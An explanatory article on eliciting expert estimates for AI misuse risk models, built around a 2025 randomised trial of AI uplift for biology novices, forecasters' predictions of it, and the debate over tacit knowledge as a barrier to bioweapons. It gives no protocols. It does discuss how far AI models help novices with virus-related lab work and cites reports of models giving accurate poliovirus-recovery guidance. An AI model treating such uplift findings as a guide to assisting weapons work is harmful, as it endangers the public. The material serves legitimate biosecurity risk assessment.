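# Eliciting risk estimates that need both machine learning and domain expertise

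## Estimates that no single field can supply

A quantitative risk model of artificial intelligence (AI) estimates how much harm the use or misuse of AI systems might cause. The modeller takes a harmful event, such as a cyberattack or the deliberate release of a pathogen, splits it into the steps that have to happen first, gives each step a number and combines the numbers. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors this way since the 1970s. The practice is only a few years old for AI, and part of the interest in it comes from regulation. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods without defining them, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

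There is no data for many of the numbers in a risk model, so modellers ask experts to estimate them. Some of these estimates need knowledge from more than one field. A machine learning researcher may know what a language model can do but not what goes wrong in a laboratory, while a virologist who knows the laboratory may have barely used the model. There are several ways to get a usable estimate from experts who each know part of the answer, and they suit different kinds of question.

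### Chains of nodes

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute the risk of misuse from four quantities: how many people or groups would attempt the harmful act, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, merge actors and tries into a yearly number of attempts, which gives a short formula:

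expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Each uncertain quantity in a model like this is a node. The probability of success usually gets nodes of its own, one for every step of the attack, and if the attacker needs all of the steps, the modeller multiplies them:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that step k succeeds given that every earlier step has succeeded. (Where an attacker has two alternative routes to the same point, with chances a and b, and can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).)

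One node can greatly change a model's estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million of damage, and three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The product is 0.02, so the model predicts two successes and $2 million of damage a year. If an AI system raises the last probability to 0.3, the product becomes 0.06 and the predicted damage rises to $6 million. The increase from 0.1 to 0.3 is the uplift, which is how much access to an AI system changes a person's chance of success. If an expert estimates 0.3 when the true probability is still 0.1, the model's damage estimate will be three times too high.

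The words "given that" in the definition of pₖ make it a conditional probability, the chance of one thing assuming another has already happened. A burglar's chance of emptying a particular safe tonight is tiny, but if he is already at the safe with the combination, it is close to one. A chain needs the second probability, because earlier nodes already account for the difficulty of getting that far. An expert who gives the overall chance instead counts that difficulty twice.

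Experts can misread a conditional question even after it has been explained to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes a study of human error in power plants that asked how likely condition X, if it happened, was to lead to Y. Several experts instead estimated how often X happens. The organisers cleared up the confusion at the start of the first workshop and kept stressing the point through the second. One expert still answered the wrong question, and the study's leader excluded that judgment from the result.

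Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system useful for writing malware is probably also useful for keeping it from being detected. An expert who estimates a late step, assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, should therefore also lean towards assuming a fairly capable system, since a weak one would have been less likely to get the attacker that far. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

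### Asking people for numbers

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people's judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that elicitation gathers and integrates existing knowledge but does not necessarily create new knowledge, and that anyone who can collect data should do that instead. For AI misuse, the data are mostly missing. Nobody has a record of how often novices with a given AI system have carried out a given step of a biological attack, and waiting for real attempts to provide one would be dangerous.

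A single number doesn't show how sure an expert is, so modellers usually ask for a three-point estimate, which is a best guess with a low and a high value around it. An expert might put a node's probability at 12%, with 5% as the lowest plausible value and 30% as the highest. That range describes the expert's doubt about the probability, not differences between attackers or chance in any single attempt. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each estimate (for probabilities, a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1), draw one value at random from each node's curve, and compute the resulting harm. They repeat this to produce a spread of possible harms.

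Groups tend to need more structure than individuals, because confident people dominate discussions and others fall in line. The oldest remedy still in wide use is the Delphi method, which dates from the early 1950s and whose core principles *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Several of the AI studies use a descendant of it, the IDEA protocol. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, and the procedure runs as follows:

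1. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. The group sees the estimates and discusses them.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate, changed or not.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each estimate, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. An expert might give a range of 5% to 30% with 80% confidence, while a more doubtful colleague gives the same range with 60%. The colleague's probability curve then has to spread further beyond the bounds. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), this method is meant to reduce the biases that distort experts' confidence; people asked for, say, a 90% interval tend to make it too narrow.

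*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes discussion as a way to clarify ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, rather than to produce agreement. Opinions that still differ are combined mathematically, and the choice of average matters once the differences follow the lines between fields. Murray and colleagues also bring superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, into the discussion to probe the experts' reasoning.

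Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. The protocol specifies how a group should arrive at its estimates, but not who should be in the group. Murray and colleagues' answer is to recruit experts with a working knowledge of both frontier AI systems and the domain where the harm would occur, but such people are rare, probably more so in biology than in cybersecurity.

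### A novice at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting biological tasks without a teacher. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. One node could be the probability that a novice with an AI system's advice completes a given task from such a trial in the time allowed. This is a cross-domain node, meaning that estimating it requires knowledge of both AI systems and another field. The probability depends on at least three things.

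The advice that a system gives a novice can differ a good deal from the advice it is able to give. Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, often use questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. In their trial, 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image. A machine learning expert who has watched people use these systems knows something about how they respond to a vague question or a bad photograph and how often they are confidently wrong, which a biologist who has seen only the benchmark scores doesn't know.

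Even correct advice may not be enough at the bench, because written instructions leave things out. Some laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice or apprenticeship and find hard to write down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey such skills better than text. A domain expert (a specialist in the field where the harm would occur, here a working laboratory biologist) knows how much correct instructions leave out, while a machine learning expert can only guess.

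The third part is how participants respond to failure, which is routine in laboratory work. They could try each task as often as they liked, so success depended partly on whether they noticed that an attempt had gone wrong, could describe the problem, believed the system's explanation, and kept trying. It's not obvious who knows this. People who teach beginners have seen their typical mistakes, but with a human instructor in the room, and people who study how others work with chatbots have seen them trust wrong answers, though probably not during a failing experiment. Of the three parts, this is the one where a panel is most likely to have no expert and where a trial is most useful.

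Cybersecurity has nodes of the same kind, such as the probability that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware, given the hardest security benchmark task its AI system can solve. Estimating this probability requires inferring from that one task what else the system can do, and knowing how much of a real attack would still be difficult for the group.

### When the parts come apart

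The obvious remedy is to split the node in two and have machine learning experts estimate what the system can do and biologists estimate what would follow.

Murray and colleagues give reasons for and against dividing a node finely, and these also apply here. Smaller pieces are more self-contained and easier to estimate, since nobody has to consider several things at once. But a person who estimates a large node implicitly draws on every route to success, including routes nobody wrote down, and dividing the node into named pieces loses some of those. Worse, the people who estimate the pieces may each have a different mechanism in mind, and then the combined figure describes no coherent situation. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a node whole when dividing it would add more error than it removes.

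A cross-domain node is separable if someone can fully describe the AI capability without knowing what happens later in the scenario, and a domain expert can make an estimate from that description alone. Suppose the task required a single document, and the AI system had no further role once the novice had a correct version. Without needing to talk to each other, a machine learning expert could estimate how often the system produces a correct version, and a biologist could estimate how often a novice with a correct version succeeds.

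A node is interacting if its parts depend on each other, so that the advice that matters depends on which errors the novice makes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laboratory faults come in two kinds, those that a user can easily put into words and those that a user has to notice by eye. The system correctly diagnoses 95% of the first kind and 45% of the second. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 70%, so the machine learning expert reports that "the system solves 70% of laboratory problems". But nine in ten of the problems that novices run into are of the second kind, so for them the system is right only 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50% of the time. The biologist's estimate is off because it relies on the 70% figure, even though neither expert has made a mistake.

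This example can be repaired if the machine learning expert gives two figures instead of one and the biologist supplies the mix of faults. The node is then separable again. But someone first had to recognize that the difference between faults described in words and faults identified by eye mattered, which took knowledge of both novices and AI systems. The mix of faults must also not depend on the system's advice. If bad advice leads novices into new faults, the biologist can't list the faults without knowing the advice, which the machine learning expert can't describe without knowing the faults. A description written in advance would solve this problem only if it covered every exchange a novice and the system might have.

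Most real nodes lie between these extremes, and the same trial can contain both kinds. Hong and colleagues found from the transcripts that participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for one task. For another, which required choosing the right materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI put in their first requests sooner than the group without it, but got the materials right about as often. A rough test is to ask the domain expert to list everything they would want to know about the AI system before giving a number. If a machine learning expert can answer the list without asking anything about the user, the node is close to separable. More nodes should pass this test when the AI system carries out the step by itself, because the estimate then doesn't depend on a novice or the novice's errors.

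### Four designs

There are four main ways to arrange the people.

In a mixed panel, members from several fields each estimate the same node. This assumes that every member can form a sensible view of the whole node, if necessary by learning from the others in the discussion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran into trouble with this in a study of leaks through reactor valves, which needed knowledge of valves, pipe failure and risk modelling. The organisers put all of the questions to all of the experts and let them skip any they felt unqualified to answer, but few did. The experts afterwards rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5, but neither the project team nor the reviewers thought this a very effective solution, and the study's report named the issue as a possible source of bias. The Commission concluded that it should find people comfortable with all of the areas, or else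 narrow the problem.

In paired elicitation, one machine learning expert and one domain expert produce a single estimate together. The method assumes that they can find out in conversation what each needs from the other, and that the number they agree on reflects what both know rather than who argued harder.

In sequential conditioning, one group estimates the AI capability, another estimates the outcome given that capability, and the modeller combines the two estimates, essentially by multiplying them. The link between the groups is often a capability scenario, a written description of what an AI system can do, which respondents assume is true when they estimate the outcome. The modeller assumes that this description includes everything about the system that affects the outcome.

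The last design is briefing, in which outside specialists present evidence to the estimators but give no estimate themselves. In nuclear practice, these specialists are called "resource experts". They explain their data, including all its limitations, and answer questions. Briefing assumes that the estimators can understand evidence from outside their field and give it the right weight.

Given these assumptions, the choice of method depends mostly on whether a node is separable or interacting. For a separable node, sequential conditioning is a strong choice. It needs no expert in both fields, and nobody has to answer outside their competence. When a new AI system comes out, only the capability estimate has to be redone, and the biologists' answers can be reused. For an interacting node, the same design fails in a way that is hard to notice, because each expert can answer their own question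 correctly while nobody can see that the answers don't fit together. The two kinds of knowledge have to be combined before anyone settles on a number. A pair does this most directly. A mixed panel does it if the discussion is good enough, and a briefing does it only to the extent that the estimators can question the specialists, since a prepared talk has the same weakness as a prepared description.

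The opposite mistake, treating a separable node as if it were interacting, is less serious, but it uses up the time of experts who are hard to find and invites machine learning experts to give opinions about cell culture. The ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has ten nodes and five levels of AI capability, so it requires fifty estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. With that many estimates to collect, a modeller can't arrange a long conversation between two fields for every node and has to decide which nodes need one.

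## The 2025 wet-laboratory trial and the three groups that forecast it

Modellers usually don't find out whether an expert's estimate for a cross-domain node was right. The 2025 wet-laboratory trial of novices is an exception, because 77 people predicted its result before anyone knew it. They gave one estimate for novices with AI and another for novices with only the internet. The second estimate concerns only laboratory work, so a biologist should be able to make it without knowing anything about AI. Only estimating the difference that AI makes requires knowledge of both biology and AI.

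### How the trial worked

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, ran the trial to see whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used low-risk materials. Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so "novice" here means someone with little laboratory experience who may well have studied biology.

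Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI systems. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm (arms are the groups a trial compares). They had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

Both arms had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and no teaching except on safety. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The internet arm could search, watch videos and read forums, but couldn't post questions, and the organisers blocked AI tools on the study's computers and network. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests. The AI arm also got GPT-5, which came out two weeks before the trial ended.

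Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples from both arms and shuffled them together before passing them on. The team registered its main measure before the participants started, and its analysis plan before anyone learned who had been in which arm. Registering these early makes it hard to search for a flattering result afterwards.

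The primary endpoint was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up exercise in handling small volumes of liquid and a further task in measuring genetic material.

### What the novices managed

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without, is 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit Active Site's own summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

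The trial was too small because its planners expected many more people to succeed. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would succeed, and chose a sample size that gave a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates that occurred, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

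The planners had built their figures from pilot simulations, task by task, much as a risk modeller would:

| Task | Internet arm: assumed | Internet arm: observed | AI arm: assumed | AI arm: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The assumption about the internet arm was almost exactly right for growing cells. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write that novices did much better at this task than anticipated, since many people thought it depended on tacit knowledge. The other two assumptions were more than three times too high. The planners also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but that was the one task where the AI arm did slightly worse.

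The best single-task result for AI was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other arm (p-value 0.059). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p-value 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so the 0.025 is weak evidence on its own. But the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, which also suggests that AI helped.

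Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model allows for differences in task difficulty and personal skill, but it assumes that the effect of AI is related across tasks, so results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. For the three core tasks, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a "typical" task of this kind outside the trial, it is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The claim that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed comes from this estimate. It is a reasonable best guess, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how the trial had gone, and much of the information behind it must come from the easier tasks that many people completed.

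There is also some evidence from people who didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) These counts overstate the evidence because the same people take the steps in sequence, so a few participants who get far in a task raise the figures for every step along the way. A fairer analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. In that analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

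The results also show why a modeller needs conditional probabilities. Nobody could attempt to produce the virus before succeeding with the cells, so the 12% of the internet arm who produced it had done both. If assembling DNA were unrelated to the other tasks, 18% of those people would have managed that too, or about 2% of the whole arm, but the actual figure was 6.6%. In the AI arm, the same calculation gives about 3%, against an actual 5.2%. The counts are tiny, but it looks as though the people who were good at one task were good at the others. A modeller who multiplied experts' estimates of how often novices succeed at each task separately would have got an answer well below the actual rate, even if every estimate had been right.

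### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their forecasts of the percentage of each arm that would complete all three core tasks. The table gives each group's median forecast (half the group answered higher, half lower). The last two columns are calculated from those medians.

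| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | +20 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. So all three groups overestimated the novices in both arms and expected AI to help.

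Chance does not explain why the virologists' forecasts were too high. Five successes in 76 give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14% for the true success rate with the internet alone, and four in 77 give roughly 2% to 13% with AI. The superforecasters' 8% falls within both intervals, and their 16% is slightly too high. The virologists' forecasts of 30% and 40% are far above both intervals.

In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors says that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement. The internet arm is therefore valuable in its own right, because a modeller can now give a panel the measured figure instead of asking for an estimate, at least for these tasks and this amount of time.

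### Did the generalists really do better?

Parry and colleagues say that forecasting skill may matter more than domain knowledge for predicting trials, but that one somewhat noisy result can't settle the question. They don't conclude from the medians that a risk modeller should consult superforecasters instead of virologists.

The statistical support for the ranking is weak, as none of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.179 for the internet arm and 0.065 for the AI arm. For the superforecasters against all the domain experts, the values were 0.727 and 0.239. The 0.727 is surprising, given medians of 8% and 20%. A likely reason is that the test compares averages, and a few very high forecasts could bring the superforecasters' average close to the experts' without affecting the median.

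The researchers also ran a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the existing forecasters, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This gives some support for the ranking, but the bootstrap only accounts for chance in who was in each group. Because everyone forecast the same trial, it can't show how they would have done on a different one.

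The virologists look worse when their whole forecasts are scored, including the range around the best guess. Parry and colleagues did this for 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The top 15 people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. A random draw of 15 participants would include about three virologists on average, and would include none only about 1.5% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the virologists' poor showing. But the 12 questions all concern one trial, and someone who set the general level too high would have lost points on most of them, so they are closer to one test than to 12.

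The virologists were the furthest off on absolute success rates but seem to have predicted uplift better than the superforecasters. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' post-hoc estimates are 1.32 for the core tasks and 1.42 for a typical task.

This is only arithmetic on group medians, and it is fragile. The ratio of two medians can differ from what the group's members believe. Suppose three forecasters expect AI to raise success from 10% to 20%, from 20% to 22% and from 30% to 90%. The ratio of the medians, 22% to 20%, is 1.1, but the median of the three forecasters' own ratios is 2. A group that starts at 30% also has less room for a high ratio, since it can't predict more than a 3.3-fold increase. Adding the biosecurity experts to the virologists removes the advantage, because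 the ratio for all 47 domain experts is 2.0. Most importantly, the trial doesn't show which group was closer on uplift. The observed ratio was 0.79, lower than either group's, and the interval around the post-hoc estimate of 1.32 easily includes both 1.3 and 2.

Which group gives the higher estimate for the AI arm depends on what a modeller asks for. The virologists' direct forecast was about eight times the observed success rate, and the superforecasters' was about three times. If the modeller instead asked each group only for a multiplier and applied it to the measured 6.6%, the virologists' estimate would be about 9% and the superforecasters' 13%. If the modeller asked how many percentage points AI adds, the estimates would be about 17% and 15%, with the virologists' again higher.

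### Why specialists might overrate novices

The virologists' median for the internet arm was more than four times the actual success rate, even though they should have had the advantage on this forecast. The survey doesn't show why. One plausible reason is that virologists mostly see beginners who have a supervisor and a working set of instructions, and the trial's participants had neither. Another is that someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times may no longer notice how many small decisions it contains.

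The trial's planners made a similar error despite having more information. Hong and colleagues write that the work proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. Anyone who pictures the work going roughly as it should may therefore make this error, not just virologists.

Superforecasters may have benefited from knowing about trials rather than laboratories. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies, and a forecaster who knows this will lower their estimates. Superforecasters may also have been warier of a goal that required success at three separate tasks. Or they may simply tend to forecast low numbers, which happened to suit this trial. That tendency would produce poor forecasts of AI systems' benchmark scores, which Parry and colleagues mention have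 been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

None of the three groups was chosen for its knowledge of machine learning. Some members may have had that knowledge, but the survey can't show whether it improves forecasts. A machine learning expert who had watched ordinary people use chatbots might have expected the AI arm to struggle. One who mainly followed benchmarks might have been more optimistic than the virologists, because in early 2025, according to METR's post, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The survey therefore compares generalists with domain experts, but it doesn't show how either would do against, or together with, people who know the AI systems.

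### Evidence since the trial

AI helps novices far more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, to complete with or without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

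The accuracy behind the multiplier was low, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary. The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice using them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest AI models by themselves 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices failed to draw on much of the models' ability, even before any laboratory work.

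An expert who had seen only these results would probably have predicted a large effect in the laboratory. But answering a question correctly and completing weeks of practical work are different measures, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't show how much of the difficulty is in the manual work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis of the trial. Of the 77 participants, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most people seemed to have had a good plan but failed to carry it out in the lab.

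The notebooks showed, however, that many participants had requested several alternative components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 of the 56 participants used the right components, and four of those chose an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

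Trial co-author Joe Torres told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The choice of expert depends on why people fail. A biologist is the right person to ask about the node if people fail because they lack hands-on practice, but if they fail because the AI system gave them a bad plan, the answer depends on the system and will change with the next release. The two explanations also matter to a wider dispute over how far unwritten skill protects against biological weapons.

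Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse. As a rough illustration, if a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had still succeeded at the bench, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who reached a workable plan may have been the more careful participants. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have fared. A count within the AI arm also can't be used to infer what the internet arm would have done.

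Only another trial can settle this, and none with 2026 models appears to have published results by early November 2026. MATS's *Active Site*, a project description from a research fellowship programme, mentions a new 2026 novice uplift study that should supply chat logs, notebooks and surveys. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were much smaller, with ten participants or fewer. Newer tests of the models themselves include OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. These tasks measure the AI system's share of the work and involve no novice at a bench.

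According to METR's post, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes repeating such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests in between. It also warns that a trial measures both the model and the users' skill with it, so a result can go out of date as people get better at using AI, even if the model stays the same. When the forecasters answered again after learning the 2025 result, their median for the AI arm of a 2026 repeat was 7%.

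## The dispute over tacit knowledge in biological weapons work

Biosecurity specialists were arguing about what holds novices back long before the wet-laboratory trial. Some say the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily write down, so an AI system that gives written advice changes little. Others say people can put most of this skill into words, so a system that explains things well removes much of the obstacle. The two camps will probably give a modeller very different estimates of a novice's chance of success.

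### The case from weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists about how they had learned their work. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the Americans needed about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons, even with recruits from the best universities. A Soviet institute staffed with leading virologists took five years, even though it had experienced weapons scientists from another facility to train them.

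Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence is a case in which a factory received written instructions without the people who wrote them. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received samples and detailed protocols (400 pages, by her account on the podcast), and its staff tried for two years without success. The designers then came to work beside them, but adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

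The factory's staff were professionals with state funding, which puts them far ahead of a novice with a laptop. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI would only provide more written instructions, which the factory already had, and that a novice couldn't tell whether they were right. She also thinks a weapons programme needs more than individual skill, because teams develop knowledge that no single member has and lose it when the members separate. Covert programmes make this worse, because their leaders separate people who should be talking to each other and appoint loyal people over competent ones. She says on the podcast that the South African programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

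In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera adds the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera says that several unrelated things went wrong, and that the cult's experts lacked experience with the specific steps.

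Apart from their age, these cases are limited as evidence about AI because readers of a 400-page document can't ask it questions. The visiting designers may have brought hands-on skill to Kazakhstan, or they may mostly have answered questions, some of which an AI system could also answer. The factory was also producing a weapon in quantity, a much bigger job than growing a virus in a dish.

### The case for putting it into words

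In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give false comfort when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate, and which stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. They split the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI system could explain each one.

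Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned from the internet, but he carried out a series of difficult chemical syntheses and wrote down what he had learned for others to use. His notes covered how he chose between options, dealt with unexpected problems and prepared mentally. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* reports their claim that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. If an amateur could learn this without a teacher and write it down, it's harder to believe that such know-how passes only from person to person.

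Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they criticize the usual benchmarks for overlooking how much AI can help both people with some skill and people with none.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Robert Wiblin in a January 2026 interview that the Virology Capabilities Test had undercut the claim that AI could never get past the tacit knowledge barrier. Test-takers read about an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and must pick every correct explanation from a list. The best model of early 2025 scored about 45%, roughly twice what specialists scored in their own areas and slightly above the 40% or so scored by teams of experts. Moulange accepts that a written test can't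 easily cover physical handling.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue instead that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. If they are right, it may not matter much that advanced techniques take years to learn.

Breivik's case is weak evidence for a general claim, though. He worked with chemicals, which are more predictable than living cells, and one success doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up. The poliovirus conversations tested the advice but not whether a novice could follow it. The argument also depends partly on how it defines tacit knowledge. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone writes it down, then every success at writing some down counts by definition as shrinking the barrier,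 including the parts nobody has managed to write down yet. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts have narrowed the term to tips that people can put into words.

### Four things called tacit

"Tacit knowledge" refers to at least four different things in this dispute, and they are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices worked only on computers, conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit technical knowledge. They cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 work for the existence of that barrier, but much of what she meant was skill that people can't learn at a computer. Zhang and colleagues do say that the physical laboratory remains an open question.

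**Bodily skill** is the trained use of hands and eyes. A protocol may call for a liquid to be handled gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the amount and the instrument. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move liquids successfully with a pipette. A reader with laboratory experience commented on her essay that this was slightly exaggerated, and that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions. The 2025 trial gives Olvera some support. Hong and colleagues first required participants in the warm-up exercise to pipette to within 5% of the target, but so few managed it that the organisers relaxed the limit to 10% on the second day.

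**Unwritten tricks** are facts that someone could state in a sentence but nobody has published. Hear This Idea's guest gives an example from physics. Western scientists didn't believe the Soviet Union's measurements of the quality of sapphire, which were much better than their own. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his colleagues the method. The measurement used a greased thread, and the Soviets had greased theirs with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. An AI system with this information could have given it to them in a few seconds. But the British needed about a year of practice to match the results, so they needed physical skill as well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that they kept trying all that time partly because they had seen the method work.

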